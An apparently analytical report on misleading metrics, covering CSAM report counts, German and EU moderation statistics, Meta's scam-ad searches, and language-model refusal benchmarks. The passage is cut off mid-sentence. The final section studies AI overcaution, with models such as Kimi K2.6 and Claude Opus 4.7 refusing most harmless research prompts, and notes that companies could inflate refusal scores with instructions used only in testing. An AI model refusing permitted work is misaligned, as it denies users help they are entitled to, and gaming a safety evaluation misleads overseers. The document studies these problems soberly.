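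Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC's later figures for the whole year make this less certain. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 1.5 million AI-related reports. The other categories in NCMEC's breakdown add up to about 330,000, roughly five times the total for 2024. Only about 7,000 of these concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM. Another 30,000 concerned attempts to create it with an uploaded file and a written prompt, and 145,000 concerned people who used AI tools to "engage with or alter" an abuse file without a written prompt. For 133,000 reports, NCMEC couldn't tell what part AI had played. AI-related reports did increase, but some of that increase may reflect more AI companies scanning and reporting.

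NCMEC also found that police could not act on any of Amazon's 1.1 million reports, because Amazon supplied no location or suspect. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports didn't include the file or its hash either. An Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company had deliberately designed its systems not to keep information about the content or its user. Amazon could not name a user because it had collected the files from the public web, but it could have said where it found them, which would have let NCMEC ask the websites to remove them.

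In a letter to Grassley dated April 22, 2026, Amazon (2026) described what people found when they finally reviewed the files. They confirmed 4,376 of 1,098,047 reports as CSAM. The other 1,093,671 (99.60%) were false positives, and Amazon retracted them. It gave NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed material. Over nine months, the public account of what Amazon had reported changed from AI-generated images, to known images of real victims, to almost entirely false positives.

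### How a filter can be 99.9% accurate and nearly always wrong

A precision of 0.4% sounds like the work of a broken filter, but a fairly accurate one can produce it when the thing it looks for is very rare. Let p be the share of files that are CSAM, s the share of CSAM that the filter flags, and f the share of harmless files that it flags by mistake. Then

precision = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Amazon has disclosed only that it scanned "billions" of items. If it scanned 2 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 4,376 confirmed files make p·s about 2.2 in a million, and the 1,093,671 false positives make f about 547 in a million. The filter would have wrongly flagged about one harmless file in 1,800 and correctly passed more than 99.9% of them. It still raised 250 false alarms for each confirmed file, because harmless files greatly outnumbered abusive ones.

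The assumed number of files scanned affects only the filter's error rate. If Amazon scanned 10 billion files, the filter wrongly flagged about one in 9,100 harmless files, but its precision was still 0.4%.

Suppose a filter with the same error rate, one in 1,800, scanned a suspect's hard drive where one file in 1,000 was CSAM. If it caught all the CSAM, a million files would yield 1,000 correct flags and about 550 wrong ones, for a precision of about 65%. Precision therefore depends on how common CSAM is in the files scanned as well as on the filter's accuracy.

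Amazon said it had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. Software can match files that closely resemble a known image as well as exact copies, and a looser threshold accepts weaker resemblances. A loose threshold was sensible for cleaning training data. If there were 2 billion files, Amazon needlessly discarded about 0.05% of its data, which hardly matters when training a model. The mistake was to use the same threshold for reports to the authorities, where someone has to deal with every false alarm.

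Amazon could have afforded to check the files first. If a reviewer needs ten seconds per file, 1.1 million files take about 3,050 hours, or a year and a half of one person's full-time work. Amazon Photos, the company's photo storage service, already has people verify hash matches. In 2025 it reported 21,437 images linked to 3,069 accounts. That is nearly five times as many images as Amazon confirmed in its training data, from about a fiftieth as many reports.

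Amazon's count was a poor proxy for abuse from the start. The company's wish to avoid missing anything resembles the defensive filing Takáts described. But the case isn't evidence of a Goodhart effect, because nobody has shown that Amazon's reports once tracked abuse more closely and stopped doing so because of outside pressure.

### Meta's reports and the police who received them

Meta sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025, about half of everything the CyberTipline received. The best evidence on their quality comes from the New Mexico trials. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's Exploited Children Division, testified that she wrote to Meta in 2023 that its reports lacked credibility with the police. She said Meta kept reporting the same memes and viral posts, and its reports on hacked accounts named only the original owner, which led detectives to the wrong person. About two-thirds of the country's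 Internet Crimes Against Children units had declined to accept Meta's tips, according to *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026).

Jonathan Talley, who commands New Mexico's unit, testified that a majority of Meta's reports were "junk tips". He said about 75% of its reports for the state required a warrant because nobody at Meta had reviewed them, a higher rate than for any other platform. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court accepted that this placed a particular burden on the state's police.

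The 75% figure reflects the work that reports create for investigators more than the quality of the reports. A report of a real abuse video still needs a warrant if no Meta employee has opened the video. The word "junk" comes from one commander, who was testifying for the state that was suing Meta. The refusals are stronger evidence of poor quality, because a unit that turns away tips risks missing a child in danger and has little reason to do so if the tips are good. But McNulty was describing a past period, and her figure doesn't show how many good reports the units lost along with the bad.

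Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, testified that federal reporting requirements were the reason the company sometimes sent too many potentially useless tips (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). The law gives Meta a reason to report when in doubt, but it doesn't require Meta to send the same meme repeatedly or to omit that someone hacked an account.

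In a letter to Grassley in May 2026, Meta (2026) listed more specific improvements. It said it had made over 100 technical changes since May 2024, including adding the last known location to Instagram reports. It had also fixed a fault that attached gore unrelated to children, and another that produced duplicates after it expanded its scanning of Instagram in mid-2025. Meta attributed part of the burden to a coding error at NCMEC. The two organisations had agreed on a new category for less serious sexual conversations, which NCMEC was supposed to pass on for information only, but the error sent these reports straight to the specialist units. By Meta's account, fixing it cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching those units by about 45%. That drop in reports to police had nothing to do with children's safety online.

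NCMEC agrees that Meta's reports have improved. McNulty testified to progress over the last two years or so. In August 2026, NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies he had questioned had "significantly" improved their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). NCMEC is in a good position to judge because it sees the reports. It depends on these companies to cooperate and takes money from some of them, including Meta, but it still criticized them severely in the spring. Neither NCMEC nor the committee has published figures on whether police make more arrests or find more children as a result.

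Even excellent reports would leave out much of what concerned the New Mexico court. The court found that the greatest harm in grooming and sextortion came from Meta's algorithms recommending adults and teenagers to each other. According to a 2019 internal document, 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. If Meta stops making such recommendations, it prevents abuse that it would otherwise have had to report, so its count will be lower than if it keeps making them and diligently reports the abuse that results.

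### Other companies

Grassley's inquiry covered eight companies, which together sent 81% of the CyberTipline's reports in 2025. NCMEC's complaints about the six other than Amazon and Meta show how little we can learn from the number of reports.

| Company | Reports in 2025 | NCMEC's main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Over 3.6 million | Routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation |
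| Snapchat | Over 752,000 | Police called over 80% of the reports they gave feedback on unusable |
| Discord | Nearly 490,000 | Left out location or account details for people in reported chats |
| xAI | Over 135,000 | More than 90% unusable at first, for lack of user information |
| Grindr | Over 111,000 | Only 4% included any location, down from 35% in 2024 |
| Roblox | Over 65,000 | Rarely reported sadistic exploitation of children |

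The Snapchat figure covers only reports that officers responded to, and they may be more likely to respond when a report annoys them. The share of unusable reports could therefore be lower among all reports.

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, shows how much can change without any change in abuse. NCMEC raised the missing user information with xAI's staff and then went over their heads to X Corp., after which xAI resubmitted all its past reports with fuller details, including locations. The same incidents had become cases that police could investigate. By June 2026 xAI had sent another 127,000 reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*, almost as many as in the whole of 2025. That could mean more abuse, more users or better detection.

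Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, has the lowest count in the table, and NCMEC complains that it is too low. The public sent NCMEC many reports of groups that met children on Roblox and pushed them into harming themselves, but Roblox sent very few.

### What the New Mexico court ordered

The August 2026 judgment against Meta includes two orders that directly address its reports. The orders last for five years, but that period stops running during Meta's planned appeal if the company posts a bond. There are no results yet.

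#### Human review

An order requires Meta to have a person review reports of new CSAM before sending them to NCMEC if users in New Mexico posted or received the material. This should reduce both false alarms and the need for warrants. Suppose Meta's software flags 1,000 files and 300 are CSAM. If reviewers make no mistakes, the number of reports falls by 70%, from 1,000 to 300, but the police still receive every report of actual CSAM.

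The order could also lead Meta to miss real cases. Reviewers are expensive and the work is distressing, so Meta might adjust its software to flag fewer files. If it flagged only 400, of which 250 were CSAM, the police would still receive only real reports and precision would still look perfect, but 50 real cases would never reach a reviewer.

#### A 5% better detection rate

The detection order seems to guard against this. Meta must report its "rates of detection of new CSAM" within 30 days as a baseline, update them at least once a year, and finish the five years at least 5% above the baseline. According to Quartz, the state had wanted a detection rate of 99%. *Meta threatens leaving New Mexico* reported Meta's objection that it could never prove it had reached any such threshold, because calculating the rate would require it to have already found all the CSAM.

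Meta overstated how hard it is to test its detection software. A random sample of posts would have to be enormous to contain enough new CSAM, but Meta could use files that the police have already identified. Those files may be easier or harder to detect than what people upload.

The court avoided the 99% target but didn't define "rate". Under each plausible meaning, Meta could reach the target without reducing abuse.

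| What "rate of detection" might mean | How it could rise by 5% with no less abuse |
|---|---|
| New CSAM files found per month | More people upload such files |
| New CSAM files found per million uploads | The same, or users post fewer harmless files |
| Share of all new CSAM that Meta finds | Meta tests its software on easier files, or leaves encrypted messages out of the total |

Meta also measures its own baseline after learning that it will have to beat it. A cautious company would have good reason to choose a method that gives a low first figure. The order doesn't specify whether 5% means a relative increase (for example, from 60% to 63%) or five percentage points (from 60% to 65%).

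The third meaning in the table is the closest to what the judge presumably wanted, but even a real improvement by that standard could coincide with more abuse. Suppose people upload 1,000 new files and Meta finds 60% of them, missing 400. Five years later, Meta finds 63%, which meets the target, but people now upload 1,200 files, so it misses 444.

If "rate" means the number of files found, Meta could fail even if its detection improved and abuse fell. Suppose it finds 60 of 100 new files in the baseline month. It then improves its software to find 90% of what people upload, and many offenders give up, so only 50 new files appear. Meta finds 45 of them, so the count has dropped by a quarter although abuse has halved.

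The judge wanted "objective, identifiable requirements", and he refused the state's request for an outside monitor partly because its standards were too vague. But the detection target sets a precise number for an undefined quantity. The state can still challenge Meta's method, since Meta has to file progress reports with the court twice a year. Until the order takes effect, the target is evidence that Meta has an incentive to distort the measure, but not that it has done so.

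### What a fall in reports would mean

The number of CyberTipline reports fell in 2024, and there are at least three possible explanations. Meta attributes a large part of the drop to bundling, which combines many copies of a viral image into one report. If 10,000 people share the same meme, Meta can send one report instead of 10,000, which helps the police. Discord has since begun combining its reports into 12-hour batches for the same reason.

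McNulty, by contrast, described a "severe decline" in both the quality and the quantity of reports in 2024. If companies simply reported less, some of the missing reports were probably ones the police needed.

The third explanation is encryption. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company can't scan it on its servers. According to Fortune (2026), Meta employees calculated that Zuckerberg's 2019 decision to make this the default on Messenger would affect the company's ability to detect and report about 7.5 million cases of CSAM. The estimate is about detection, and people could still share the same files. Users can still report messages they receive, but two offenders who trade files have no reason to report each other.

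Removing encryption could also make report counts misleading, by raising them when abuse hasn't increased. Meta has stopped offering encryption on Instagram, and the court ordered it not to resume for the five years, but left encryption in place on Facebook and WhatsApp. Meta's reports may rise simply because it can now scan Instagram messages that it couldn't read before. The loss of privacy also matters to the people affected, including teenagers, and report counts can't show whether better detection justifies that loss.

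The totals for 2026 will probably contain another artificial drop. Amazon now has people review detections from the public web before it reports them. Its retracted reports equal about 5% of the 21.3 million that the CyberTipline received in 2025, so if nothing else changed, the next total would be about a million lower. Roblox has changed its threshold to send fewer unusable reports, and Meta has revised its process to report only conduct that meets the legal standard. Most of these changes are improvements, but someone looking only at the total might conclude that abuse was declining or that companies had stopped trying.

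A fall in reports would be better evidence of less abuse if the number of *unique* files also fell and the platform hadn't changed its software, rules, encryption or way of bundling reports. Even then, offenders might have moved to another service. The evidence would be stronger if a count from a source that companies don't control fell too.

The sources available now mostly suggest the opposite. More than 5,700 victims reported directly to NCMEC in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, though greater awareness of the service may explain some of the increase. Reports of sextortion for money, which often targets teenage boys, rose by 37% to 137 a day. AP's *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder* (2026) found in November 2026 that the companies' recent changes had not stopped the increase. In September 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds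 of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) identified more than 300 paid advertisements containing CSAM that had run on Facebook and Instagram that year. Most of them used AI to alter a photograph of a child.

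## What do regulators' counts lead platforms to do?

The detection target that the New Mexico court set for Meta has no results yet, but European regulators have collected counts from platforms for years. Germany started early with its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which applied in full from January 2018.

### Germany's hidden form

NetzDG covered social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. After a complaint, a network had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours and other illegal posts normally within seven days. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish the number of complaints and removals every six months. Fines could reach €50 million.

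The first reports covered January to June 2018. These figures come from Bundesregierung (2020), the German government's evaluation of the law.

| Network | Items in complaints | Items removed or blocked | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 11% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27% |
| Google+ | 2,769 | 1,277 | 46% |
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21% |

Facebook had fewer complaints than Google+, which Google closed the following April. Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019) attributes the difference to where each company put its complaint form. Twitter and YouTube users could complain under NetzDG from the post itself. On Facebook, the button beside a post led only to a complaint under the company's own rules, and Facebook did not count those complaints. To make a complaint that counted, users had to find a separate form through the Help Center.

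Facebook stood to gain from receiving few complaints through the legal form. It had to meet deadlines for these complaints, explain its decisions and include the complaints in its public report. In Facebook's view, ordinary complaints carried none of these duties.

In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million, mainly because Facebook's report showed only a small part of the complaints it had received. The office's president told parliament that Facebook's complaint form was relatively hidden and hard to use (Friehe, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, 2020). Facebook said the law was unclear, according to DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019). It filed a formal objection, so the fine was still not final in June 2020.

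Facebook began adding a link to the form beside each post in late 2020, and all users in Germany had it in the first half of 2021. People submitted 77,671 complaints in those six months, according to Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report* (2021), compared with 886 in the first half of 2018. (The 886 submissions covered the 1,704 items in the table, because people could list several posts on one form.) Illegal content can hardly have grown 88-fold in three years. The link probably explains most of the increase, though complaints had already begun to rise in late 2019, while the form was still in the Help Center.

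Even the new total was a small part of what users reported. By Facebook's rough estimate, people in Germany used the ordinary button about 1.5 million times in the same half-year to report hate speech, terrorism or violence, and Facebook removed about 213,000 items as a result. The legal form led to 11,699 removals. Many of the ordinary reports must have concerned legal posts, but the NetzDG figures still left out most of Facebook's moderation.

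The 2018 count was a poor proxy for illegal content from the day it appeared. Whether it also involved a Goodhart effect depends on why Facebook hid the form. Facebook built the form in response to the law, so it may have wanted to keep the official count down from the start. Or it may have only added a legal form to a reporting system that already worked, as other networks did. The public record doesn't show which.

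#### What happened to illegal content

The German government evaluated how networks handled complaints, not how much illegal content people saw. It found no sign that fear of fines was making networks delete too much, partly because they removed only about 20% of the items in complaints. That rate is weak evidence, because if only 10% of the items deserved removal, a network that removed 20% would be wrong in at least half of its removals. The government concedes in the evaluation that the data are not enough to judge the quality of the decisions.

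An earlier test came closer to measuring that. In 2016 and 2017 the youth protection organisation jugendschutz.net reported criminal content to the networks while posing as ordinary users. YouTube removed 90% of it, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. When the organisation reported the same content again under its own name, the networks eventually removed nearly all of it. Such a test is informative because the tester decides beforehand which posts should come down.

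The complaint counts still had some use. Facebook's figure looked absurd only because Twitter and YouTube had to publish theirs too, and the contrast drew attention to Facebook's hidden complaint form. Friehe also reported that several networks clearly improved their reports after his office opened proceedings against them. The government defends the reports on the grounds that the public had no reliable information on complaints and removals before NetzDG.

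### The EU code on hate speech

The European Commission has used a method much like the jugendschutz.net test to monitor a voluntary code of conduct on illegal hate speech. For about six weeks, organisations around the EU report posts they consider illegal, then record what the platforms do.

| Results published | Reported posts removed | Notices reviewed within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 71% | 90.4% |
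| 2021 | 62.5% | 81% |
| 2022 | 63.6% | 64.4% |
| 2026, under a revised code | 60.6% | 57.7% |

The figures up to 2022 come from the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022), and the last row from Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). The small rise in 2022 means little, because even if that round's 3,634 notices were a random sample of hate speech, the margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points either way.

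The reported posts are not a random sample, and the Commission warns that the figures do not represent how common hate speech is. A platform could remove all 3,634 reported posts, score 100% and leave millions of others up. The score could also fall because a platform improved. If its software starts deleting the crudest hate speech within seconds, the organisations will find mostly borderline posts to report, and the platform will probably reject more of them. The fall since 2020 could reflect harder cases, platforms that are less willing to remove posts, or both.

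It is also unclear whether platforms should remove 100% of reported posts. Facebook disagreed with the monitoring organisations about 15.5% of the posts they reported in 2022, but it left up 30.9%. At least 15% of the reported posts therefore stayed online even though Facebook did not dispute that they broke the law or its rules. According to Digital Watch's *EU monitoring highlights platform performance under revised hate speech code*, companies in the 2026 round disputed a significant share of the notices or classed them as erroneous, partly because some of the monitoring organisations had misused the reporting channels.

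Organisations with "trusted flagger" status can report posts through a special channel, and they sent 869 of the notices in 2022 that way. The removal rate for these notices was 25.4 percentage points higher than for notices sent through the channels open to everyone. Since the overall rate was 63.6%, this implies that platforms removed about 83% of posts reported through the special channel and 57% or 58% of the rest. An ordinary user should expect a rate closer to the lower figure.

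The gap had been 13.5 points a year earlier. Trusted flaggers may send better-documented notices, which would explain part of the gap. But they often used the special channel to re-report posts that a platform had already left up, and these should have been harder cases. The Commission thinks platforms increasingly treat the two groups differently. If so, they respond best to the people most likely to be checking on them, as they did in the German test. However, the overall removal rate fell while the Commission was watching it, which we would not expect if platforms were working hard to improve their score.

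### The Digital Services Act

Besides requiring regular reports, the Digital Services Act makes platforms send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. The database held more than nine billion records by October 2024, according to *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (Keller, 2024). Each record has over a dozen standard data points, but not the post itself. A researcher can look up how often the chat platform Discord removed something as a "risk for public security" but can't read the posts to see whether Discord was right.

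Keller, a former Google lawyer who now studies platform regulation at Stanford, worries about how all this record-keeping affects moderation. One moderator at a smaller platform said her team spends too much time on tasks that keep nobody safe. Others expect regulators to focus on how fast platforms resolve complaints, because speed is easy to measure. Keller writes that time targets already have a bad reputation among moderators because they encourage people to enforce the rules that take one click and neglect those that take several. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this, but Keller's evidence is a few conversations with people who have to do the paperwork.

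The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services create and pay outside auditors to check their compliance every year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the resulting documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. One auditor told Keller that he would ask what process a platform had used to choose a rule and what data justified it, but not whether the rule was right. This restraint is reasonable, since few people would want an accounting firm to decide what people may say online. But it allows a platform to pass with a well-documented process and a bad result, much as Meyer and Rowan would have expected.

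Keller nonetheless thinks much of the standardisation is justified. She argues that without records outsiders can follow, platforms "can only ever check their own homework."

#### The case for precision and recall

Davy, who used to work on safety data at the design company Canva, argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the law requires platforms to report the wrong numbers. Operational metrics count what a system did, such as removals and appeals. Evaluation metrics, such as precision, recall and prevalence, require a person to judge whether the system was right. The law requires only operational metrics, apart from vague "indicators of accuracy" for automated moderation.

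He traces this to how the Commission prepared the law. In a 2020 consultation, it asked companies which figures they already published voluntarily, and the figures listed in its question closely resemble those the law now requires. If he is right, the EU largely required companies to publish numbers they were already comfortable releasing.

Davy's main example is Meta's action against nudity and sexual content, which roughly doubled in late 2024 to 66.6 million items in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. He infers that Meta was wrongly removing more content, and in absolute numbers it probably was. But if removals double and precision stays the same, wrongful removals double too. If successful appeals had risen 2.2-fold, for instance, there would have been only a tenth more of them per removal. The appeal figures therefore don't show whether Meta's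 system had become less accurate, which strengthens Davy's argument for publishing precision directly.

Facebook resisted a similar recommendation from outside experts in 2019, arguing that ambiguous posts complicate such measures. They do, but the company was already using such measures internally. Meta now publishes an overall estimate of precision, which meets part of Davy's request.

Changing the basic list of metrics would require changing the law, so Davy suggests that regulators ask the largest platforms for precision and recall in their yearly risk assessments. Researchers could also request the companies' internal figures under the law's data access rules.

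#### The hidden form again

The act requires platforms to offer a user-friendly way to report illegal content. In February 2026, EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* described Meta's reporting process. Users first saw a long list of categories such as hate speech and bullying, all of which led to a complaint under Meta's own rules. They had to scroll down to find the option to report something as illegal. That option opened a form that required detailed legal information and could offer them the choice of reporting a breach of Meta's rules instead.

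EU DisinfoLab, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, draws on research by HateAid, which campaigns for human rights online. HateAid found that Meta's complaint process seemed designed to make people give up or choose the complaint that creates fewer duties for the platform. Both groups campaign on the issue, and neither has shown what Meta intended. But the European Commission had also reached the preliminary view that the process contained unnecessary steps, and Meta's German form had been too hard to find eight years earlier. Meta received bad publicity for that form, so it has less excuse for repeating the mistake.

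Meta has promised to make it easier to report illegal content and file internal complaints, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) reported the agreement on December 3. If the result is the same as in Germany, Meta's count of illegal-content notices will jump whether or not illegal content increases.

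#### What overturned decisions show

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. It overturned the platform's decision in 74% of cases where it could review the content, up from 59% in its previous report, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

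Platforms can get most decisions right and still have three-quarters of the disputed ones overturned, because people seldom bring a dispute unless they think they have a good case. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and gets 99% right, leaving 10,000 mistakes. If 740 people affected by mistakes bring a dispute, along with 260 people whose complaints have no merit, the centre will overturn 74% of the decisions it reviews.

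The rate also combines posts platforms wrongly removed with posts they wrongly left up, so it is not an estimate of precision. The rise from 59% could come from worse moderation, users choosing their cases better, or a different mix of subjects. Fraud and scams had become the largest category of eligible disputes by the second half of the period.

Platforms can also influence the overturn rate. When a post is no longer public, the centre needs the platform to send it a copy. It asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two, so any mistakes among the rest can't appear in the 74%. The centre has not shown that Google withheld them to hide mistakes, but a platform with many embarrassing decisions would have a motive to do so. The overturn rate is best used as proof that a fair number of serious mistakes get past the platforms' own checks.

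### Accounts removed under Australia's age limit

Since December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. An obvious way for a platform to show compliance is to report how many accounts it has removed, but that number can be a poor guide to how many children have stopped using social media.

Suppose 100 children have 250 accounts between them, and platforms remove 200 of the accounts, or 80%. If 60 of the children kept an account the platforms missed, or opened a new one with a false date of birth, most of the group would still be online. Removing the new accounts would raise the number of removals further, so the count would be highest where children were most determined to return.

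A survey of under-16s gets closer to the aim of the law if it asks what they used recently, not just whether they lost an account. It can pick up children who borrow a parent's account or move to a service the law doesn't cover. Some will deny using a platform they know they shouldn't be on, so a survey may make the law look more effective than it is. Even an accurate survey of use would not show whether the children were better off.

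### Scam advertisements that regulators search for

Meta reported removing 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, but that figure does not show how many it ran. Davy mentions a leaked internal estimate that scammers provided 10% of the company's advertising revenue. Meta replied that the leaked documents gave "a selective view" of how it deals with fraud.

Regulators can also look for scams by searching Meta's advertisement library, a public archive of the advertisements on its platforms. Nobody has set Meta a numerical target for these searches, but a regulator who searches for a celebrity's name and finds dozens of fake investment offers will draw conclusions from them. The number of scams in the results therefore works as an informal count.

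In late 2025 Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that Meta had worked to make scam advertisements harder for regulators to find in its ad library. By this account, staff identified the search terms people were using to find scams, ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent advertisements that came up. Meta answered that an advertisement it deletes from the library also disappears from its platforms, so fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams for users.

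Meta's answer is correct in that each deletion removed a real scam, but the regulator would take its search results as a sign of how many scams were running overall. Suppose 1,000 scam advertisements are running and the regulator's usual searches find 100 of them. If Meta deletes those 100, the regulator's count falls to zero, while the total falls by only 10%. If Meta had deleted 100 scams at random, the regulator would still have found about 90.

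If Reuters' account is accurate, this is the clearest adversarial case of the five, because internal documents describe an effort directed at the searches outsiders used to judge the company. With Facebook's German form, we have to guess the motive from the design. This case also comes closest to a Goodhart effect, because the searches would have been a better guide to the number of scams before Meta began to clean up their results. We can't tell how much worse a guide they became without figures for the scams users saw before and after. A regulator could look for the same tactic by comparing results for its usual search terms with results for new ones the company could not have predicted. If the new terms turned up far more scams of the same kind, the usual ones would no longer be a fair test.

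## Does a model that refuses more do less harm?

A language model can prevent some harm by declining to help, for example when someone asks it to write a scam email. Developers and researchers measure a model's refusal rate by sending it a fixed list of prompts and calculating the share it declines to answer. The test is easy to repeat on each new model. Whoever writes the prompts also knows how many are harmful, whereas nobody knows how many violating posts a platform has.

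To count refusals, researchers have to decide which answers are refusals. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, searches the first 20 characters of an answer for phrases such as "I can't". Other researchers use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers.

Refusals also count toward broader safety scores. On *UniSAFE*, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave a higher share of non-harmful responses than Google's Gemini 2.5, but most of GPT-5's non-harmful responses were refusals. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that frequent refusals contributed to the low harm ratings of Anthropic's Claude models. A refusal contains nothing harmful, so it gets the best possible rating even when there was no good reason to refuse the prompt.

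### Youden's J

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a list of harmful prompts. To catch this, testers can add harmless prompts and calculate Youden's J, which comes from the evaluation of medical tests:

J = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

A model that makes no mistakes scores 1. A model that refuses harmful and harmless prompts equally often scores 0, even if it refuses everything. Suppose two models each receive 100 of each kind of prompt.

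| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 95 | 70 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 90 | 5 |
| Overall refusal rate | 92.5% | 37.5% |
| J | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Model A ranks first by refusal rate, although it hardly distinguishes between the two kinds of prompt. Model B ranks first by J. A high J shows that a model's refusals depend on whether the prompt is harmful, but it doesn't prove that the model does less harm, since B answers 30 harmful prompts and A answers only five.

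How often a model refuses harmless prompts is a poor guide to how often it refuses harmful ones. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models whose weights anyone can download. The correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to harmful ones was −0.03, close to zero. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of the harmless prompts but still gave harmful answers to 12% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the harmful ones.

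Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusing harmless prompts and giving harmful answers are effectively independent failures, which is too strong. Without Airavata, an extreme case, their figures for the same benchmark give a correlation of about −0.4. Among the other models, those that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer harmful answers, though a pattern this weak in so few models could be chance. Qwen's results show that a model can do well on both.

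### RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on 141 research prompts about protein design. The prompts form 47 sets of three, and within each set the task stays much the same while the protein changes. The harmless version is about an ordinary human protein, and the borderline version is about one from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The "dual-use" version, whose answer could serve both research and harm, is about a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms.

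Weidener and colleagues gave each model every prompt five times in May 2026. Three judge models rated each answer on a five-step scale, from full compliance to no usable response, and the majority rating was used. To calculate J, they treated the dual-use prompts as the harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | All prompts refused (rank) | J (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% (1st) | 0.04 (13th) |
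| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% (2nd) | 0.23 (7th) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 75.0% (joint 3rd) | 0.67 (3rd) |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% (6th) | 0.30 (6th) |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% (7th) | 0.79 (1st) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% (10th) | 0.13 (8th) |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 drops from first place to 13th because it refused nearly everything, while Grok 4.20 rises from seventh to first. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and 21 of them were harmless. Because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, the extra refusals could only lower Opus 4.7's J, and the test could not have detected any improvement in how Opus 4.7 handles dangerous requests.

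This resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which a measure goes past the range where it tracked the goal. But nobody has shown that Anthropic was aiming for a higher refusal rate, so the results don't establish a Goodhart effect. The refusals may not reflect the model's own judgement either, because almost all of them cited the same general safety policy, which suggests that a filter around the model produced many of them.

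#### Which prompts are harmful?

The ranking by J also depends on whether the dual-use prompts deserve a refusal. One of them asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which seems more useful for making a treatment than a weapon. Its label reflects the toxin's legal status rather than what an answer would help someone do. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to judge which refusals were justified.

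They also wrote 15 prompts with a plainly harmful purpose, which they keep private. If these replace the dual-use prompts in the calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92, moving it from eighth place to second, while GPT-5.4 Mini's falls from 0.38 to 0.06. Grok ranks first with either set, and Kimi and Opus 4.7 stay well down the list, so the case against ranking by refusal rate holds with both.

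A yes-or-no count of refusals also hides partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro partly answered 64% of the dual-use prompts, leaving out information or adding warnings. Nine of the 18 leading models compared often responded similarly. A partial answer could be a harmless overview or a complete protocol with a disclaimer, and Weidener and colleagues have not yet analysed which these were.

Refusal rates also vary with the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's prompt. In a smaller test, Weidener and colleagues tried four versions of these instructions on five models. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 7 percentage points, but those of the other three varied by 27 to 87 points. A company could therefore greatly raise its published rate by testing its model with an extra sentence of instructions that its customers never use.

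### When one mistake is worse than another

J gives equal weight to the two refusal rates, but the mistakes behind them may not be equally bad. Let p be the share of prompts that are harmful, and let h and b be the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. If L is the cost of answering a harmful prompt and K is the cost of refusing a harmless one, then

average cost per prompt = p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)bK

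When pL equals (1 − p)K, this simplifies to pL(1 − J), and the model with the highest J always has the lowest cost, but otherwise it may not. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) makes this point about medical tests, where choosing a threshold by J means assuming costs that change with how common the disease is. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, ranking models by J assumes that one harmful answer is as bad as 999 needless refusals.

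Model A from the first example has a lower cost than Model B whenever

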